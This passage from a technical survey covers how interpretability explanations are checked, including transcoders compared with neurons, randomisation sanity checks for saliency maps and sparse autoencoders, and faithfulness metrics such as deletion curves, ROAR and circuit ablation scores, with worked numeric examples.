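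Their comparison of reconstruction with behaviour raises a further doubt, because the two measures can disagree. Reconstruction error measures how far an approximation is from the MLP layer's output. KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the approximation replaces the layer. Suppose the layer's output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. Approximating it as (10, 0) leaves about 1% of the squared size unexplained but removes the only number that affects the model's predictions. Approximating it as (0, 1) leaves about 99% unexplained, yet the predictions stay the same.

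Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and trained a linear correction to their combined output. This version had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but considerably worse reconstruction, so part of what a transcoder learns seems to improve reconstruction without affecting what the model does. Without the correction, the selected neurons did badly on both measures.

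They also compared derivatives, because a good substitute should respond to small changes in its input the way the original layer does. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored just as high, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. The neuron features therefore account for nearly all of the agreement, but the whole transcoder still matches the layer poorly by this measure.

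Transcoder features detected particular phrases better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the feature or neuron that best detected it and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase 76% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in one layer, while the transcoder has features that respond specifically to red. The labels of transcoder features also stay more accurate across weak activations, as the earlier sort test showed.

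For attribution graphs, how neurons compare with transcoder units depends on the transcoder. With 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders for Gemma had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another design did not. Using neurons also avoids the need to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

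A user might therefore start with neurons and turn to a transcoder for fine distinctions or for early layers, where neuron features are rare. The evidence for this order comes mostly from late layers of dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and from transcoders that cover one layer each. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers were the least similar to neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this result preliminary. They are also unsure whether the original model represents the extra concepts that transcoders find.

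## Checking an explanation against randomised networks

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by using the same method and input to compute maps for a trained network and a randomised one, then comparing the two. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons for the hidden units and graphs in layer tracing.

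### The two tests

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network and randomised its output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. In Inception v3, an image classifier, this cascade took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

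For the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same design. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it got more than 95% of its shuffled labels right, though its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared that network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps are the same, they can't explain how the images relate to their correct labels, such as how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis.

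Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare only how the two maps rank the pixels, one by signed score and the other by absolute value. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the maps. To find out how unrelated maps score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

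### Which maps changed

| Map | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered regions |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also fails. In one example, the guided backpropagation maps of a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation roughly copies the input when the weights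 are random.

The results for integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input are harder to judge. In maps of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several steps of the cascade. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the edge measure all stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### Why the outline survives

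Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, and IG uses the input's difference from the baseline as its multiplier. Neither multiplier depends on the weights. Suppose four pixels have the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the trained network's gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1). Gradient times input is then (8, −4, 2, −1). If randomising the weights changes only the signs of the gradient, the absolute scores are still 8, 4, 2 and 1, so their rank correlation with the original absolute scores is 1. The rank correlation between the signed scores depends on the new signs, but its average over all 16 combinations is 0.

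Pixels that equal the baseline make this worse. Suppose 80 of 100 pixels are black and the baseline is a black image. Those 80 pixels score zero in every IG map, whatever the weights are. Even if two maps rank the other 20 pixels in unrelated orders, the rank correlation of their absolute scores across all 100 pixels is about 0.98, because both maps put the same 80 pixels at the bottom.

Sundararajan and Taly made both objections in 2018, in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a reply to an early report of these results. They found that IG maps of trained and random networks were uncorrelated once they kept the signs and left out the pixels that score zero because of the baseline. They also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how people would interpret the difference between the two maps.

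The measurements by Adebayo and colleagues partly support this reply. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of IG, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincide, so by this measure IG does no worse than a method that passed. By SSIM, however, Grad-CAM stays near the top with guided backpropagation, although Grad-CAM is supposed to pass. Its enlarged maps are smooth, which may raise the score. The right measure depends on how someone will use the map. The signed scores give a reader information that depends on the weights, but a heatmap of absolute values shows an outline that would be there without any training, so IG does fail for that use.

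Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested the effect of the multiplier by removing it from IG, which leaves only the average gradient. In the running example with baseline (0, 0), this changes the scores from (3, −1) to (1, −1). For an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM scores were roughly half those of ordinary IG. The signed rank correlation was close to zero for both versions after the first step.

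The result was different for text. In a BERT network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, IG changed as soon as the top layer was random, with or without the multiplier. To score a token, Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up the scores of all its embedding values, and positive and negative scores tended to cancel. Embeddings also have no visible outline that could show through. These experiments used only about ten inputs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of the map comes from it. Without the multiplier, however, the scores no longer add up to the difference in output.

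### What an untrained network still does

The test assumes that the correct maps of a trained and a randomised network differ. Yona and Greenfeld questioned this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They argued that the choice of images confounds the comparison, and using simple tasks they designed, they found that some of the original conclusions may be due to the tasks rather than the saliency methods. For example, if the images are handwritten digits on a blank background, a network that memorises shuffled labels can tell them apart only by the pixels of the digit, so a correct map for that network also highlights the digit.

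The architecture can also produce structure in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one small filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge.

We can see this in a row of six pixels with the values 9, 8, 7, 12, 11 and 10. One network adds up ReLU(right pixel − left pixel) over all five neighbouring pairs. Only the jump from 7 to 12 gives a positive difference, so the gradient is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0), which marks the edge. A second network has the filter reversed and adds up ReLU(left pixel − right pixel), so its gradient is (1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1). The maps differ only at the two ends of the row, although the first network responds to rises in brightness and the second to falls. Adebayo and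 colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper convolutional networks, but they don't prove it.

Binder and colleagues raised another problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). Early in the cascade, the lower layers are still trained, and a channel with large activations will probably have a large effect on the output even if the weights above it are random. If two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and both get a new weight from the same normal distribution, the first contributes more to the output in about 94% of draws. A correct explanation should therefore keep some of its structure. This doesn't explain the results for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

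### What a pass proves

A pass proves that the map depends on whatever the test randomised, but not that the map describes that dependence correctly. A method that returned fresh noise for every network would pass, because two noise maps have a correlation of about zero. Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps with no correlation between their pixels score very well. Reversing the sign of every gradient would leave the test result unchanged, although the map would then be wrong about every pixel. The gradient itself passes too, although it highlighted irrelevant blocks in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST images.

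A clear failure is more informative than a pass, because nobody can use a map to find a fault in the weights if the map stays the same whatever the weights are. For methods between a clear failure and a pass, the amount the map changes is a poor basis for ranking. Binder and colleagues found that such a ranking disagrees with rankings by faithfulness, which compare a map with the effect of changing the input.

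Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of random speckle and so removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised. This needs no similarity measure, but it assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler than a random network's. A trained network might use evidence from all over an image and correctly get a complicated map.

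### Comparing paths instead of pixels

*Playing the Network Backward* applies the check to the calculation behind the heatmap instead of the heatmap itself. When layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs, the shares work like the probabilities of a random walk from the output back to the pixels. A path is the sequence of neurons visited in one such walk. The heatmap adds up the paths that end at each pixel, with their signs, and so loses all information about the neurons in between.

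The distance between two networks is then the Hellinger distance between their path distributions. If P and Q give the probability of each path in the two networks, it is

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(path) · Q(path)))

H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no path occurs in both. Suppose two networks each have one pixel and two hidden neurons. One network sends 90% of the relevance through the first neuron and 10% through the second, and the other does the reverse. The pixel gets all the relevance in both, so the heatmaps are identical. But the sum is 2 · √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.6, which gives H = √0.4, or about 0.63.

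In the cascade of Adebayo and colleagues, this distance rose sharply at the first random layer and stayed near the value for fully random networks. That value is below 1 only because some paths stop early in both networks. For the paths that reach the input, the distance was close to 1. The heatmaps changed much less. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, LRP maps with α = 2 and β = 1 kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps after full randomisation, the highest of the methods compared. The two kinds of measurement were also nearly unrelated across images, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19 in absolute value. So a heatmap can fail to show a large change in the calculation, and detecting that change by another method doesn't make the heatmap more sensitive.

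Path distance also has a weakness, because it treats neurons as different whenever their positions in the layer differ. In network A at (3, 1), the rule that follows only positive contributions sends all the relevance through h1. Swapping the names of h1 and h2, along with their weights, leaves the mechanism unchanged, but all the relevance then passes through h2 and the distance between the two versions is 1. Two equally good networks trained from different random starts could therefore be about as far apart as a trained network and a random one, so a large distance after randomisation is weak evidence that the method has captured something learned.

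### Adding a control to the test

A correlation between a trained network's map and a random network's map is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two random networks' maps are. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *GNN-VIEW* when they checked IG maps of a weather forecasting model. They randomised all the weights at once, with five different seeds, then compared the trained model's map with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with each other, and all of these maps with the input.

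The main example was a forecast made as Hurricane Laura moved over land in 2020. The random models' maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained model's maps. The architecture and the input evidently produce a common pattern, and training moves the maps away from it. The maps also had almost no correlation with the input, so in this case they weren't reproducing its outline. Results were similar for 50 forecasts chosen at random and for the 50 with the largest errors, and gradient times input did about as well as IG.

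This result is better for IG than the one on photographs, but the measure is also different. Lucatelli and colleagues used the Pearson correlation because most of their scores were almost zero, and those near-ties would have inflated a rank correlation. When they ranked whole input fields, such as temperature at one altitude, the ranking did partly follow the size of the inputs.

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, uses random weights in a different way, to test networks that plan delivery routes. He changes the location with the highest gradient score and records how often the network then chooses a different next stop. For two graph-based designs, the choice changed in 49% and 47% of cases after training, and in 12% and 14% with random weights. For an attention-based design, it changed in 47% of cases after training and 27% with random weights. Afifi concludes that part of the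 attention network's saliency comes from its architecture. However, the random attention network's options may have been so nearly tied that almost any change would switch its choice, since changing the location altered its log-probabilities by only about 0.01.

### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

Layer tracing often relies on units from a trained dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high interpretability scores for these units reflect what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One random version kept the trained token embeddings, while others were fully randomised.

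Heap and colleagues sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. They then gave the language model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the unit. For the largest model, the scores on the trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. In a control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, the scores dropped almost to chance.

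The descriptions of units in a random model can be correct. A random transformer passes on information about which token it received, so an autoencoder can find a unit that responds only to "cat", and "the word cat" is a correct description of it. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each unit's activation is spread over different tokens. Their measure, entropy, is 0 for a unit that responds to a single token and ln 4, about 1.39, for one that responds equally to four. Entropy mostly stayed low in random models but increased from layer to layer in trained models, as we would expect if later units respond to more abstract things.

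The untrained layers of a random transformer can also support useful computation, which complicates its use as a control. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of random transformers and found that the models could still learn to carry out algorithms. The similarity between trained and random models may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in the trained model than in the random one. They suggest that language is different because most words are rare, so the input already has the sparse structure that autoencoders are designed to find.

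Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions that its units write to were random and stayed fixed. In another, the directions that the units read from were fixed. In a third, the write directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, the restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones:

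| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These autoencoders are only partly random, because the rest of each one is trained. Even the limit of 0.8 allows a lot of learning. A vector of length 1 can keep a component of 0.8 along its random starting direction and still have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to it. That is a strong alignment in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The results still show that these tests can't distinguish well between units with learned directions and units that mostly kept their random ones.

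Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of the three matched only 3. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active units per input, found 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, it found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

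Some scores do distinguish trained dictionaries from untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for the image model CLIP with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores based on matching units to concepts labelled by people were much lower for both controls, but a score called CKNNA was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. A researcher can therefore test a score against such controls before using it to judge a dictionary.

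### Random features as a control for graphs

Attribution graphs also need a control, because their error nodes would make the modified model match an untrained transformer as exactly as a trained one. Interventions are better evidence, but strong enough changes to many features might alter the answer regardless of which features are chosen.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested for this with random features. Their method measures how a graph's features respond to a few related prompts, then uses the responses to sort the features into named groups, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". To check the names, they took a prompt about one US state, suppressed that state's groups and amplified those of another state. The swap succeeded if Gemma 2 2B then output the second state's capital. As a control for each swap, they changed the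 same number of randomly chosen features in the same layers. In another control, they ignored the groups and changed the features with the most influence in the graph.

Across 2,450 pairs of states, swaps using the named groups succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for the most influential features. The method also beat random features for book characters and their authors (77.8% against 0%), products and company founders (41.7% against 7.6%), and paintings and painters (18.9% against 1.1%). Birardi and Paulo searched for the best amplification strength for each swap, but they did the same for the controls, so the search alone can't explain the gap.

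The controls rule out the idea that any sufficiently large change would have the same effect, but they don't confirm the whole chain of steps in the graph. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo counted the best combination of city, state and capital groups, and amplifying features that directly promote "Austin" can produce "Austin" even if the model never infers that Dallas is in Texas.

### Composed weights in an untrained network

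Composed weights can't fail the weight test the way guided backpropagation does, because they are computed without an input whose outline could appear in the picture. In a fully connected network with random weights, every pixel of the composed picture is a sum of products of random numbers, so the picture looks like static. A clear stroke or edge in a trained neuron's picture must therefore come from training, though this doesn't prove the neuron responds to that shape.

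Random weights in a convolutional network produce visible structure. With a single row of pixels and four layers of filters, each 3 pixels wide, a neuron in the fourth layer covers 9 pixels. The numbers of paths from these pixels to the neuron are 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1. The products of random weights along the paths partly cancel when added, so the typical size of a composed weight grows with the square root of the number of paths. The weights at the centre are therefore about 4.4 times as large as those at the ends, and a picture of them would show a blob in the middle that comes entirely from the architecture.

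Some virtual weights in a transformer are outliers even before training. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 with 256 components each is typically about 0.06 in size. The small language model of Turner and colleagues has 21 million virtual weights between its inputs and its output tokens, and the largest of that many random dot products would be about 0.3. Random weights can also pass a fixed threshold, such as the four standard deviations that WeightLens uses for GPT-2. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so if the weights were random and normally distributed, around three would pass for every feature. In addition to the final check that WeightLens already makes, a researcher could shuffle the weights and count how many still pass.

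## Measuring faithfulness by intervention

A map can pass the randomisation checks and still be wrong about which parts of the input matter. Users also need a way to choose between methods, because methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The usual way to test an explanation is to change the parts it ranks highly and measure how the output changes. The explanation is faithful to the extent that its ranking matches the measured effects. Researchers run such tests on pixels, words and hidden units, but the scores depend heavily on how they change them.

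### Removing and restoring parts of the input

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher replaces the highest-scoring part of the input with a neutral value, then the next highest, and plots the output after each step. If the highest-scoring parts support the output, the curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from an input of only neutral values and restores the real parts in the same order. It should rise quickly, so a larger area under it is better.

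In network A or B at (3, 1), integrated gradients (IG) with baseline (0, 0) ranks x1 first. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 1, and then setting x2 to 0 lowers it to 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives a curve with an average height of 1. In the opposite order, the outputs are 2, 3 and 0, and the average height is 2. The deletion test favours IG's order because a lower average is better. The insertion test, where a higher average is better, also favours IG's order, with an average of 2 compared with 1 for the reverse.

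Two common measures for text remove tokens once instead of tracing a curve. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when only the top-scoring tokens remain, perhaps the top 20%. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when only those tokens are removed. The two can disagree when the text repeats evidence. If a film review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", a map that highlights only "wonderful" may do well on sufficiency, because that word is enough for a positive prediction, but badly on comprehensiveness, because "superb" still supports the prediction after "wonderful" is removed.

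All these tests use the order of the scores and ignore their size. Comparing sizes is harder because inputs can interact. At (3, 1), IG credits x1 with 3, but setting x1 to 0 lowers y by only 1. With x1 at 0, x2 becomes the larger input, so its contribution changes from −1 to 1, which offsets 2 of the 3 lost.

This mismatch doesn't mean that IG is wrong, because no pair of scores could match all three results. Removing x1 lowers the output by 1, removing x2 raises it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the scores would have to be 1 and −1 and also add up to 2. The test also has to use the map's own baseline. From the baseline (1, 1), IG gives (2, 0), and setting x1 to 1 does lower the output by 2. If a researcher computes a map against a black image and then tests it by painting pixels grey, the test uses a different baseline from the map.

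### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

In a trained network, the output can also fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the evidence needed to classify them, and most of the original drop occurred because they were unlike the training data.

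Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). A researcher computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each with the mean colour. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition and repeated the procedure for 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image datasets. As controls, they used a random ranking and a simple edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

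Plain gradients, IG and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, the ordinary average is 0, but the average square and the variance are both 1.

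However, as in Shah and colleagues' retraining test, the network being tested is not the one the map explained. Suppose a classifier recognises buses by their wheels, and the map correctly highlights the wheels. A new network trained on pictures without wheels can learn to use the windows instead, so accuracy hardly changes and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a good ranking. They argue that a drop in accuracy is more reliable evidence, since it means the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

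Their own check on artificial data shows how the two tests come apart. Each example has 16 features, and only four of them contain information about the label. The features are

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive, a is zero for the other 12 features, η is noise shared by all 16 and ε is separate noise for each. The researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative features began to go, at 75%.

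Hooker and colleagues take this as support for retraining, and it does support retraining as a way to find which features contain information about the label. But the original model also used the other 12 features. If x1 = z + η and x2 = η, a model can recover z exactly as x1 − x2, although x2 alone contains no information about z. The linear model could cancel the shared noise in the same way, so removing the 12 features hurt its performance. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four remaining features.

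The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7 and the researcher paints them grey, the grey area still has the shape of a 7, and a new network can learn to recognize it. A blurred map also marks some of the surrounding pixels, so painting over the marked area hides the shape better.

Some evidence suggests that smoothness affects ROAR scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a related measure called ROAD. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM scored slightly better than a method called InputIBA in a ROAR test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap. In the same test, accuracy for IG and guided backpropagation did not fall until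 70% of the pixels were gone, a difference too large to attribute to smoothing without further evidence.

### Words, random baselines and the choice of replacement

Retraining a large language model for every map is impractical, so researchers have looked for better controls. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random sets of tokens of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove or replace the rest, and compute

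retained signal = [s(kept tokens) − s(empty input)] / [s(full input) − s(empty input)]

where s is the model's score for its prediction. They repeat this with 50 random sets, and the share of them that the explanation beats is its win rate. About 50% is what a random explanation would get.

In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input scores 0.50. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retained signal is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. With the same model and explanation, replacing the other words with words from other examples instead of deleting them gives a score of 0.61, a retained signal of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

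Basu and Chakraborty ran both versions on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English datasets. They tested two kinds of explanation, attention weights averaged over all layers and heads, and gradients. The results for Llama 3.2 show how much the replacement can matter:

| Explanation and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
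| Attention, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient, same task | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Attention, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the most extreme case, the first task, attention looks slightly better than gradients under deletion and far worse under replacement. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 model and dataset combinations tested with attention across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap between the deletion and replacement scores was only 1.7 percentage points. The evidence for an explanation is stronger when the two scores agree, as they did for Qwen 2.5 on the sentence task (77.3% and 77.5%).

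The random baseline matters at least as much. Under deletion, 18 of 56 explanations of English tasks had win rates below 50%. Of these, 14 came from gradients, which often gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, so "worse than random" is a strong description for those, but without the baseline nobody would have noticed any of the 18. Basu and Chakraborty also compared their test with one that uses raw comprehensiveness scores, on sentences in written reasoning. The results differed in 44% of 120 cases, and in nearly all of those the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not, because removing almost any sentence damaged the output.

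The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, the win rate of attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts. The model's accuracy on this two-way task ranged from 52% to 74%, so some of these explanations describe a model that did little better than chance.

Faithfulness tests also need to control how much text remains. One family of tests keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, which avoids choosing a cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods with larger scores therefore keep more words. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while IG kept 18. The random scores also got a better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089.

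Their solution is to raise every score to a power, chosen separately for each map so that the average score equals a fixed value π. Suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first keeps 1.11 words on average and the second 1.7, although both rank the words in the same order. The second set of scores is the square roots of the first, so the two methods get the same result at the same π.

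With the amount of text controlled, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral models, as expected. On comprehensiveness, however, at least three established methods did no better than random on average on each model. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average on both models, but on one of them its lead came from a single dataset of yes/no questions. Without that dataset, raw attention was slightly ahead. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context for these tasks or whether the maps put the most important words in the wrong order.

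### Training a model for the test

Both studies still give models inputs unlike their training text. Masking can be worse than deletion if a model was not trained on masked text. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens in GPT-2's input with a marker for unknown words, attention's win rate fell from 59.8% to 12.9%.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose training the model on masked text from the start. They consider an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance and training covered the altered inputs that the intervention produces. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which each token has been hidden with some probability, so a masked token is an ordinary input for it. A token's attribution is the drop in the output's logit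 when a mask replaces the token.

This deals with the unfamiliar input without retraining a second network, so the model under test is the model in use. It doesn't deal with interactions. A single token's score is the measured effect of masking it, so only changes to several tokens can test the scores. If 0 is the mask in the running example, the scores are 1 and −1, which would mean no change when both inputs are masked, but the output falls by 2. Repeated evidence is also still a problem, since masking "wonderful" leaves "superb".

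The approach also requires a new model. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B, which also has other interpretability constraints, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Someone who has to explain an existing model could fine-tune it on masked text, but would then be explaining the fine-tuned model.

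### Scoring a circuit

For circuits, the researcher intervenes on hidden units instead of inputs. Let m(M) be the chosen output of the full model, often the difference between two logits. Let m(C) be the output when everything outside circuit C is ablated, m(C̄) the output when the circuit itself is ablated, and m(∅) the output when everything is ablated. The two scores that Arora and colleagues use, each with averages over a set of inputs, are

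faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. Researchers need both scores because a high faithfulness score doesn't rule out redundant neurons outside the circuit. Suppose two neurons u and v are both 1 and the output is u + v, capped at 1. Keeping u alone preserves the output, so the circuit {u} has a faithfulness of 1. But ablating u also preserves the output, so its circuit completeness is 1, the worst value. The full network always scores perfectly on both, so researchers also report a circuit's size.

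In network A at (3, 1), setting h1 to zero takes y from 2 to 0, and setting h2 to zero changes nothing, so the circuit {h1} is perfect. In network B, setting h1 to zero takes y from 2 to −2, setting h2 to zero takes it to −6, and setting both to zero takes it to −10. The same circuit {h1} has a faithfulness of (−6 + 10)/(2 + 10), or 0.33, and a circuit completeness of (−2 + 10)/12, or 0.67. Deletion tests on the inputs can't reveal this difference within the networks' shared range.

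Zero is only one possible replacement. Mean ablation uses an average instead, and resample ablation is another name for activation patching. For network B, the choice changes the verdict:

| Replacement, circuit {h1} | Network A: faithfulness, completeness | Network B: faithfulness, completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| Activations at (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Mean over (3, 1) and (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 2, −1 |

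In network B, h2 is 10 at (0, 0). Replacing its actual value of 8 with 10 lets h1 raise the output to 4, twice the correct value. The attribution score of h2 changed sign between the same two baselines. With activations from (1, 3), no score can be computed, because the output there is also 2 and the denominator is therefore zero.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such choices matter in real language models as well. Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had described it in terms of connections between components but had tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues retested this circuit and two other published ones with different procedures, and found that seemingly minor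 changes often changed the scores significantly.

They list six choices a researcher must make: the size of the units, whether to ablate units or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. Ablating a unit affects every component that receives its output, while ablating a connection affects only one of them. Restoring a circuit's activations during a run on an altered prompt lets the restored signal leak out through connections outside the circuit, which doesn't happen when everything else is ablated during a run on the original prompt.

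Miller and colleagues prefer mean and resample ablation to replacing activations with zeros or random noise, which can push the model far outside its normal range. For the name task, they take replacement activations from the same sentences with three different names. Because the grammar is the same, the ablation removes information about the names but preserves the model's general processing of English. A circuit found this way explains how the model chooses between names, given that everything else works. They conclude that the ablation is part of the task's definition, and that there may be no single correct circuit for a behaviour.

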